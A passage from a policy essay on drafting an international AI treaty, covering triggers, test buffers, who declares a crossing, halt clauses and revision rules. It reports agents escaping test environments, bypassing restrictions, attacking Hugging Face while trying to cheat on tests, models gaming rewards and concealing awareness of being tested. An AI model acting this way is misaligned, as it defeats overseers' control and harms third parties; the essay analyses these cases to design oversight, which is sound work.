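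Checking a model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to tell whether it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models. All six had internal signals that distinguished test questions from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs gave no hint of awareness. Newer commercial models may mention their suspicion more often. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models.

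Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested that the results were unreliable. A treaty would have to provide for such a refusal. Counting it as "no crossing found" would exempt the models best at detecting tests, while counting it as a crossing would force a government to halt a system that had done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to treat it as an unfinished test, with a deadline for a better one and no release of the model in the meantime.

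Better tests are possible. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) place a model in a simulated job inside an AI company to see whether it sabotages safety research. In a related account, AISI says its more realistic setup substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another method, tried on a model trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers got it to behave in the test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's weights, which a state would be reluctant to give to a rival's inspectors.

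A clean record is not fully reassuring either. METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. The parties should therefore compare test results with incident reports from real use, and treat a large gap as a reason to test again.

### What a buffer costs

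A buffer reduces the chance of missing a dangerous system but increases the chance of stopping a safe one. The table below illustrates this with assumed figures, not estimates for any real model. In this example, a treaty body tests 100 models with ten runs each. Ten of the models are dangerous and would succeed half the time, while the 90 safe models would succeed a fifth of the time.

| Declare a crossing at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a dangerous model | False alarms among 90 safer models | Misses among 10 dangerous models |
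|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes (no buffer) | 3% | 38% | 3 | 3.8 |
| 4 successes | 12% | 17% | 11 | 1.7 |
| 3 successes | 32% | 5% | 29 | 0.5 |
| 2 successes | 62% | 1% | 56 | 0.1 |

Without a buffer, more than a third of the dangerous models go undetected. Setting the threshold at three successes catches nearly all of them, but about three quarters of the alarms are then false because most of the models are safe. Governments would not accept months of halted work with so many false alarms. The February 2026 international report by Bengio and colleagues describes a similar "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can lock in ineffective measures and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

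A second test eases the trade-off between stopping safer models and missing dangerous ones. On the same assumptions, a test of 40 runs with a threshold of 14 successes has an error rate of about 2 percent in each direction. If three successes in ten led to that longer test instead of a long halt, fewer than 1 percent of the safer models would be stopped, and about 7 percent of the dangerous ones would be missed. The state would have to hold the system back only until the testers finished. This works when runs take hours or days, as with simulated attacks, but it would not work for a biology trial lasting eight weeks.

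These figures cover only random error. If a model performs below its true ability because the testers lack skill or because it recognizes the test, all the lines in the table are in the wrong place, and a longer test reduces only the random error. The buffer needs an extra margin for this. Nobody knows how large that margin should be, so the parties would have to agree on a figure and revise it as incidents showed what the tests had missed.

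The buffer also has to allow for progress between tests. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If tests are six months apart, models can complete tasks 1.7 times as long by the next test at the slower pace, and 2.4 times as long at the faster pace. A buffer based on the November estimate would have been too small three months later, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Testing frequently is probably less disruptive than setting a very wide buffer, because it doesn't require anyone to stop work.

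### Who decides, and who has to prove what

Someone still has to declare that the trigger has been crossed. The treaty could give that power to the state where the system was developed, to any party that complains, or to a joint body of national AI safety institutes, or it could use a formula instead.

| Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| The developing state | In practice its rivals, which must persuade it without having the evidence | It finds reasons not to declare a crossing |
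| Any complaining party | The developing state, which must show that its system is below the line | Rivals complain in order to slow it down |
| A joint body of institutes | Depends on whether a majority has to vote to declare a crossing or to clear the system | Deadlock between rival blocs |
| An automatic rule | Built into the formula, as in the three readings of the 50 percent threshold | The formula gives an answer when the test itself has failed |

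The state developing the system knows the most about it and can act fastest, without revealing its secrets to anyone. It also has the most to lose from a finding that the trigger has been crossed. Letting it make that decision would be tolerable only if it had to publish the test results within days and another party could demand a repeat test.

If a complaint set off the response by default, as in the Iran snapback, the accused state would have to prove that it had not crossed the trigger. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's own view that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe, so even an honest government might never be able to clear itself. A complaint should therefore lead only to a joint test by a fixed date. If the developing state refused the test, its refusal could count as crossing the trigger.

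A joint body is the most promising of the four for judging evidence. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. They list seven governments with such institutes or similar ones, and China is not among them. China would be unlikely to accept findings from a network in which it was not an equal member. If it joined on equal terms, the body could split evenly in the cases that mattered most, and the default would then apply. The members would also need the right to publish their conclusions. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says readers should not treat the report as robust formal oversight, though it adds that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

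An automatic rule avoids the vote and suits a test with a countable result, such as the number of completed runs on an agreed network. It would have given some answer in both April and May. It would have worked badly for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the result depended on how to treat conduct that the scoring rule might not have foreseen. The tuna commission's formula has a similar weakness, so the commission checks each year for exceptional circumstances.

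Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, also a senior author on the biology trial, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. A high score on today's tests does not prove that, so he wants researchers to design tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Righetti's approach gives developers little reason to want better tests, because a weak trial like the one in biology leaves them free to continue. With today's tests, Miotti and Wasil's approach could amount to a ban on any system near the threshold.

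A treaty could divide the burden of proof. Below the buffer, a state would owe only the test results, and anyone alleging a crossing would have to produce evidence. Once a result fell inside the buffer, the burden could shift automatically to the state, which would have to show through the longer test that its system was below the threshold. The joint body would run that test and rule on disputes about cheating or evaluation awareness. If the body could not agree by the deadline, the system would count as having crossed. That default would sometimes stop a safe system, but it would give the state holding the evidence a reason to hand it over quickly. It would also give a rival on the joint body a reason to stall, so the treaty should let the state clear its system by passing the agreed test, unless a majority voted that the test was invalid.

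## Writing the required response

Once a system counts as having crossed the trigger, the responsible state needs to know exactly what it must stop and by when. Drafters can check their wording against real cases, because AI companies stopped work several times in 2026 after their agents broke into computers or got round restrictions. The best-documented case began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents got out of their isolated test environment, and between July 11 and 13 hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had directed them to attack anyone.

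### Six responses in order of cost

| Response | How soon a state could do it | What an outside party could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the other parties | Hours | The message, but not what it leaves out |
| Share test results | Days for raw results, weeks for a full account | The documents; with access to the system, outside testers could repeat the tests |
| Secure the model weights | Hours to seal one model, months to harden a whole company | Almost nothing without inspectors on site |
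| Restrict release | At once, if the model is not yet out | Whether the model is on sale and what it refuses to do |
| Stop internal use | Hours | Very little, unless an employee reports a breach |
| Stop training | Minutes to hours for each run | Perhaps a fall in computing activity, if the developer doesn't fill the machines with other work |

Notifying another state takes little effort, but a government can only pass on what its companies tell it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access would be a likely reason for Washington and Beijing to notify each other. Both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. In August the US government was still relying partly on goodwill. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay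 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asks California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The duty to notify also has to include updates, because one notice will rarely be enough. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

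When a party shares test results, it can choose what to leave out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13. The agents first got around their restrictions in May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own network on July 19. A treaty should therefore set the period to be examined, from the earliest sign to the last known act. The cost of investigating is modest. Experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

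Sealing the weights of a single model is quick, but protecting everything else takes much longer. OpenAI (2026) said in a July 28 update that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that led the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and most of the teams involved met their targets only by early summer.

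A restriction on release is the easiest response to check, but it would have done nothing in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype and the agents were running in an internal test. When OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could see that the model was not on sale, but they could not see what the company was doing with it.

A model that has passed its tests can still be dangerous to use internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. If researchers rely on a model for their daily work, stopping its internal use could be more disruptive than stopping a training run, so the last two rows of the table might belong in the opposite order.

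Stopping a training run can be difficult in practice. Under a rule that OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. On September 20, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were then confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

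A pause also leaves the model with whatever it has learned. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident. A clause with a behavior trigger should probably require the developer either to return to an earlier checkpoint or to stop training the model permanently, since otherwise it could wait out the halt and continue training the same model.

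### What the halts of 2026 covered

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use internet tools; then reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products; smaller training runs after the first two weeks | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; until August 28 for the largest planned run |
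| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own; higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Training in lower-risk environments | Several weeks for training; some environments were still paused on August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Attempts by AI agents to break out of the restricted environments, as a security test | Until October 1 |

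None of these halts stopped all the company's work, and each leaves questions that a treaty would have to answer.

The most important choice is which systems a halt covers. OpenAI's July halt mainly affected models that had not attacked anyone, including Astra, which had parts of its training halted. That made sense because other models shared the same research infrastructure and were trained with similar methods. A treaty halt limited to the offending system would have been narrower than what the company did voluntarily. OpenAI applied its new monitoring to all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. A treaty could define its scope the same way if the parties agreed on the tests that rank the models.

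The activities need equally careful wording. In September OpenAI announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The phrase "with tool-use" might limit only inference or all three activities. If it limits all three, the early stage of training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, could have continued. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when the pause ended, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference," which suggests customers could use its released models throughout. A company can leave such points vague, but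 a rival government would want to know whether the early stage of training had stopped.

The list of activities to halt has to include evaluation, because the July attack happened during an evaluation. A halt on "training" alone would not have stopped the dangerous activity. But if all evaluation stops, nobody can find out whether the repairs work.

Safety research raises the same difficulty. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see whether learning to cheat would lead to worse conduct, and in simulations the model tried to break out and attack other systems. Both exercises were valuable, but a strict halt would have forbidden them. An exemption for "safety research" would be easy to abuse, though, because a developer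 can describe almost any training run as a way of learning how a model behaves. It would be better to base the exemption on conditions that someone can check, such as isolated computers, complete records and a rule that no model trained during the halt may enter a product.

Drafters should also avoid giving the developer an alternative to halting. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes an early Google DeepMind framework under which the company, if its safeguards were not ready in time, would put development on hold "or implement additional protocols." If a treaty included that option, a state could always choose the protocols instead of halting.

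The companies were also slow to tell outsiders when their halts began and ended. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic, too, disclosed its slowdown only afterward. OpenAI's September pause became public on September 25, while it was in force, but with no end date. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI counted this as 11 days after the pause began, but it counted from September 20, when it stopped the single affected run, so the wider pause was shorter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*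 (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, so a rival that had stopped work in return would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

### Who has to stop

The largest choice is whether every party to the treaty must halt when a system crosses the trigger, or only the party whose system crossed it. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B and one of its systems crosses the trigger. If only A must halt, a three-month halt cuts its lead in half, and an eight-month halt puts B two months ahead. If both must halt, A is still six months ahead when they restart, however long the halt lasts.

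A one-party halt therefore favors whoever is close behind. Such a halt puts the burden on the party that failed to control its system, which seems fair and gives every government a reason to supervise its companies. But the country with the most capable systems is likely to encounter new kinds of failure first, and if it expects to lose its lead by reporting them, it has a strong reason not to look for them. The companies faced a mild version of this incentive in August. After OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

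An all-party halt favors the leader, because the followers lose time they would have used to catch up. It also favors countries outside the treaty. The leader no longer has to fear that reporting a crossing will let a rival overtake it. This answers part of President Trump's complaint in September that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot." However, one party's careless mistake would also stop the careful parties, and a false alarm would stop everybody. A party that was falling behind could stage an incident to stop the leader.

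A compromise would halt only the party that crossed the red line and cap the others. The others could keep working, but until the halt ended they could not release or start using a model more capable than the best halted model. In the example, B could spend six months catching up with A and would then have to wait for the remaining two months. B would give up only the chance to overtake A during the halt, and A would risk losing its lead but not falling behind. The cap on releases would be easy to check, but checking the cap on internal use would depend on inspection.

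Every party should also have to check its own systems for the same fault. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to investigate, and on July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic might have found them eventually, but this search took little more than a week and didn't require the company to stop anything first.

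### The completed clause

The trigger drafted earlier requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a system gained or sought serious unauthorized access. The other half of the clause could read as follows, with deadlines that are again only examples:

> 1. A party has reasonable grounds as soon as a developer under its jurisdiction has them. All deadlines run from that moment unless stated otherwise.
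> 2. Within 24 hours, the party shall ensure that the developer stops the system, keeps all its records and seals the weights of every model in it.
> 3. Within 48 hours, the party shall notify the other parties and the owners of the computers concerned.
> 4. Within 72 hours, the party shall halt all training of the developer's models at least as capable as the least capable model in the system. It shall also halt any evaluation or internal use in which those models can run code or reach a network. It shall tell the other parties what has stopped and what continues.
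> 5. A released model may stay on sale if the safeguards around it would have prevented the access.
> 6. Investigation, repair and the tests that this treaty requires may continue on isolated computers with complete records. No model trained under this exception may enter a product.
> 7. Within 14 days of the notice, every party shall have its developers search their records for similar access.
> 8. Within 30 days, the party shall give the other parties a full account of the event, with all test results.
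> 9. Until the halt ends, no other party shall allow its developers to release or start using a model more capable than the best model halted.

Paragraph 1 prevents a government from delaying its duties by not asking its companies what they know. The government would need to make developers report within hours, because its own deadlines would already be running.

### The clause against the July timeline

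Hugging Face meets the definition of a serious target because its computers store AI models. The agents also ran code on dozens of its servers, well over the alternative threshold of ten computers in 30 days. The trigger was therefore clearly met, but it is much less clear when the duties began. The table shows three possible starting dates.

| Duty | Due if the clock starts July 5, when OpenAI opened a security incident | Due if it starts July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Due if it starts July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | What OpenAI did |
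|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system (24 hours) | July 6 | July 17 | July 21 | Began stopping the tests on July 19 |
| Notify (48 hours) | July 7 | July 18 | July 22 | Disclosed its role on July 21 |
| Wider halt and statement of its scope (72 hours) | July 8 | July 19 | July 23 | Restricted tool use soon after the incident and paused some training in late July; announced the pause on August 18 |
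| Full account (30 days) | August 4 | August 15 | August 19 | Published its technical report on August 26 |

Counting from July 20, OpenAI's conduct compares fairly well with the clause. It stopped the tests and disclosed its role on time. However, its halt was narrower than paragraph 4 requires, its statement of scope came 26 days late, and its full account came a week late. The attack had also been over for a week by July 20, so a clause that took effect then could only have prevented a later attack.

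If the clock had started on July 5, the wider halt would have been due three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had evidence to act on by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one internal team saw an agent access the internet against the rules. In June, agents gained administrator access to an internal server that supplied software to the test environments, and by July 4 their activity had overloaded it. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the cyber tests. The company says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not realize how much the agents were communicating.

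The draft leaves it unclear whether the clock had started by July 5. The agents had bypassed a permission setting without OpenAI's consent, so the access was unauthorized. But a software server does not obviously count as a computer that stores or monitors AI models, so the access may not have counted as serious. The list should also include any computer that keeps an AI system isolated. The second gap is in paragraph 1. One team at a company can have grounds that its leaders lack, so the clause should count what any employee responsible for running or monitoring the system knows. Otherwise a company could postpone its duties by keeping its teams from talking to one another.

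The trigger's presumption against developers whose records cannot rule out a reported break-in is too broad. By July 16, Hugging Face had reported an attack by an AI agent, but OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face about revoking login details that its agents had used. Read literally, the presumption would apply to every developer with gaps in its records and could halt much of the industry. A report of an attack by an unidentified system should instead oblige all developers to search their records within, say, 48 hours. The presumption should apply only once some evidence points to a particular developer.

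GPT-5.6 Sol causes a different problem because it was already a commercial product in July. Agents running on it copied private test data from Hugging Face. They shared a message board with the prototype's agents, so the definition of a system covers both models. Under paragraph 5, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol only if the safeguards in the commercial version would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI believes they would have. In its own tests after the break-in, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The joint body should repeat these tests, but the draft does not say whether sales may continue in the meantime.

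A separate incident at the US Department of Education shows how the clause would handle conflicting evidence. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. Even a failed attempt on a government network would meet the trigger. But by late September OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt, and the department said it had found no evidence of impact on its website or databases. The presumption relies on a report from the computer's owner, so a credible report from an outside researcher would have no fixed effect. Such a report should at least oblige the developer to search its records.

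The September incident would probably not have met the trigger. The agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot, which was not on the list of serious targets, and it did not take over any computer. Yet OpenAI paused all three activities for its most capable models, because its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Kahn points out that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter controls in August. A treaty could cover such escapes with a second, more sensitive trigger. If a system got out of the environment meant to contain it, the party would have to stop that system and notify the others within the same deadlines. The wider halt would follow only if the system had also gained serious access or if the party could not show within 72 hours how it got out.

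## Ending a halt and revising the terms

The clause drafted above starts a halt within 72 hours but does not define when it ends, even though paragraph 9 restrains the other parties "until the halt ends." The halted party would claim the right to decide for itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and its rivals would reply that the halt lasts until they agree to lift it. A government that cannot foresee how a halt would end also has good reason never to declare one.

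Older treaties offer little guidance on when a halt should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nine agreements on weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria that would end the whole treaty once met. Most only regulate how a dissatisfied party may leave. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote a public statement in which campaigners call for prohibiting superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

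### Four tests for an ending

Finke proposes four tests for any condition that would relax limits on AI. The condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real danger even when companies work to satisfy its wording and other groups work to keep the limits in place. It should be verifiable, so that every party can tell when it has been met. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving a government a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. Finally, it should have precedent, meaning that earlier agreements have used such a condition successfully.

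He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He puts sovereignty second because he assumes that no party can switch off another's machines, so a government that feels trapped can break the agreement and lose little except its reputation. He also assumes that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He bases the ranking on judgment rather than a formal model. For ending a halt, verifiability should probably rank higher, because a rival that cannot tell whether a restart was justified has little reason to respect the next halt.

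| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety, judged by experts or shown in tests | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No stated condition, so only the consent of all parties ends the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

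These are Finke's grades for an agreement that limits all large-scale training. Some of them change when the question is how to end a single halt. For example, the absence of incidents becomes almost worthless, because a system that nobody is running cannot cause any.

It is simplest to end a halt after a fixed period, but the halt then expires whether or not anyone has found the fault behind it. Developers can spend the time preparing to resume at full speed, and lobbyists can time their campaigns to the expiry date.

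Rivals' consent to ending a halt is easy to verify, but requiring it gives each rival a veto. In the earlier example, where country A is six months ahead, country B gains from the halt for the six months it takes to catch up, then loses because the halt also caps its own models. If the halt could end only with B's consent, it would probably last about six months, whether the repair took two weeks or two years.

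An expert body's usefulness depends on the question it has to answer. Finke considers asking a council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments would then be delegating their most important judgment to a council that might weigh unemployment or rogue AI differently than they do. He also considers giving the council a list of narrower problems, like the prize problems that mathematicians set one another. The narrower approach suits a halt after a break-in because the experts can investigate how the system got in and whether the repair works.

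The most accurate condition for ending a halt is proof that the safeguards work, but the test result depends heavily on who tries to defeat them. Finke describes a defense against jailbreaks that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. No tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A release condition therefore has to specify who attacks the safeguards, for how long and for what reward.

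OpenAI has already built something close to a release test for the July break-in. It gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its commercial safeguards, and Astra never did. Clean runs cannot rule out rare break-ins, so it is much easier for such a test to show that a repair helped than that break-ins have stopped. OpenAI also wrote the test itself, and a developer could train a model to behave well in that one situation.

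### An ending for the draft clause

The best arrangement is probably to require proof of a repair, with experts running the test and fixed dates to prevent delay. The clause could continue as follows, again with example deadlines:

> 10. The halt lasts until the party has shown the joint body how the system got in and what the developer has changed, and each halted model has passed the agreed test with those changes in place.
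> 11. The joint body shall finish the test within 30 days of a request. Work on a model that passes may resume, unless a majority of the body finds the test invalid.
> 12. The party shall notify the other parties at least 48 hours before any halted work resumes.
> 13. If a halt has lasted six months, the parties shall meet to review the test. The halt continues during the review.

Paragraph 10 covers how the system got in, which investigators can usually establish from records, but not why it tried, which they may never learn. A developer could therefore close one gap and leave the model as likely as before to look for another, so the test should include situations the developer has not seen. Testing each model separately lets work resume in stages, as it did at OpenAI in August.

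Paragraph 13 is the hardest to accept. If nobody can make a certain kind of model safe, the halt has no end date, and the government concerned will think about leaving the treaty.

### How long the treaty lasts, and who may leave

Finke recommends a five-year term for the agreement as a whole, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on its proposals after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments mainly to research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Finke would instead impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

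A fixed five-year term spares negotiators a question that nobody can answer yet. Its weakness is that the halt ends unless governments agree to extend it, so a government that wants to resume development could reject every proposal until the term runs out. Scher and colleagues, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that five years would be enough. Their conditions for lifting restrictions include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, and they would prepare for a halt lasting decades.

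Finke's proposal assumes a cap on the computing power used in training, and only some of its reasoning applies to a clause triggered by behavior. Under either design, countries outside the treaty are a threat, damage to reputation is the main penalty for cheating, and governments would disagree about what counts as safe. But a compute cap restricts harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so the parties need a way to raise it step by step. A rule against unauthorized access prohibits nothing that a lawful developer needs to do, so it can be permanent, although the halts it triggers have to end. Finke suggests that limits based directly on dangerous capabilities might likewise need no relaxation, though he doubts that anyone can yet define them so that companies could not game them.

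The notice period for withdrawal depends even more on the compute cap. Finke would let a party leave after "extraordinary events," a phrase from several arms treaties, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data center would take 12 months, but the fastest completed data center for advanced AI took about four. Four months' notice would therefore let the parties resume work before the outsider caught up. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building advanced AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

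If a government left to escape a halt, its developers could resume training the day its notice expired without building anything, so construction times are the wrong basis for a behavior clause's notice period. Under a simple four-month rule, a government could also give notice as soon as a halt began and be free of it before the six-month review. The treaty should instead keep a departing party bound by any halt that began before its notice expired, and by any obligations arising from a break-in that happened before then. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a comparable rule, under which a withdrawing state that is party to an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. But no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and nobody has tested the rule.

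Even without a withdrawal clause, a state could still leave the treaty in some cases. The general law of treaties allows a state to leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's rise could qualify. Governments also dispute one another's withdrawals. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still do not recognize its withdrawal.

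### How fast a named test expires

A capability trigger needs a test, and a test can go out of date before the treaty's first review. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from Epoch AI, a research group, is a good example because its record is public. Skill at math is not itself a red line. The best score was about 5 percent when the test appeared on July 11, 2025, according to a Chinese news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave 6.3 percent a few days later. Epoch said at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

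Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, about 14 months after the launch, Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the only problem no model had yet solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

Many negotiators would have expected a treaty threshold of 50 percent, set in July 2025, to last for years. GPT-5.4 Pro would have been below it, but GPT-5.6 Sol, at 83 percent, would have far exceeded it. The trigger would then have applied to every new leading model, and the parties would have had to halt them all or ignore the clause.

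The test also changed while the scores were rising. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. The early and late scores are therefore not strictly comparable. A government facing a halt that spring could have blamed the test with some justification, since 19 of the 50 problems had errors.

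The treaty should therefore define the ability and leave the choice of test to a technical body. That body would have to introduce a harder test before the best models neared the top of the old scale. Harder tests are available in mathematics. Astra solved only 2 of 68 open problems in a newer Epoch set, henry notes. A behavior trigger lasts longer, because breaking into a hospital's network means much the same whatever the model's ability. Its details can still become outdated. In the July case, the list of serious targets did not include the software server.

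### Changing the details without a new treaty

Governments normally change a treaty by amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also has a quicker procedure called adjustment. The UN Environment Programme's page *Article 2* gives the current rules. The parties can change the limits and dates for chemicals already covered, based on scientific assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the voting developing countries covered by special rules and the other voting parties. The adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

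At some meetings, governments adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The table gives three examples, with dates from UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1993 | 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |

In these three cases adjustment saved only about a year, but it bound far more countries than amendment did. The adjustments of December 1995 applied to all parties by August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). By contrast, it took until 2014 for every party to ratify the four amendments adopted in the 1990s. The next amendment, agreed at Kigali in October 2016, took effect in January 2019 after 65 countries had ratified it, as IISD's *Kigali Amendment enters into force bringing promise of reduced global warming* (2019) reports.

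Even adjustment would be too slow for AI, because its two six-month waiting periods add up to a year, nearly as long as Tier 4 remained useful. An AI treaty could reduce each period to 30 days for test versions, numerical thresholds and the list of serious targets. Changes to the red line, who decides, or the duty to halt should still need an amendment, because governments are unlikely to give up their right to ratify such changes.

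The protocol's voting rule is harder to copy. Its original text, also published by UNEP, required adjustments to be approved by two-thirds of the voting parties, representing at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. An equivalent rule based on computing power would give the leading AI states most of the control. In a treaty between only the United States and China, any majority rule would require both to agree. Scher and colleagues favor requiring few parties to approve changes so that the agreement can respond quickly, but two leading states could then loosen the limits together while other countries bore part of the risk.

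### Moving the trigger before it is met

A quick way to revise the terms is also a quick way to escape them. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before activating it, and a government could do the same with a threshold that one of its companies was about to cross. Four rules would make this harder:

1. A stricter threshold takes effect at once, but a looser one applies only to systems whose training starts after the parties adopt it.
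2. The parties may not vote on loosening a trigger while a system is in its buffer or under a halt because of it.
3. For six months after a change, testers run the old test alongside the new one and publish both results.
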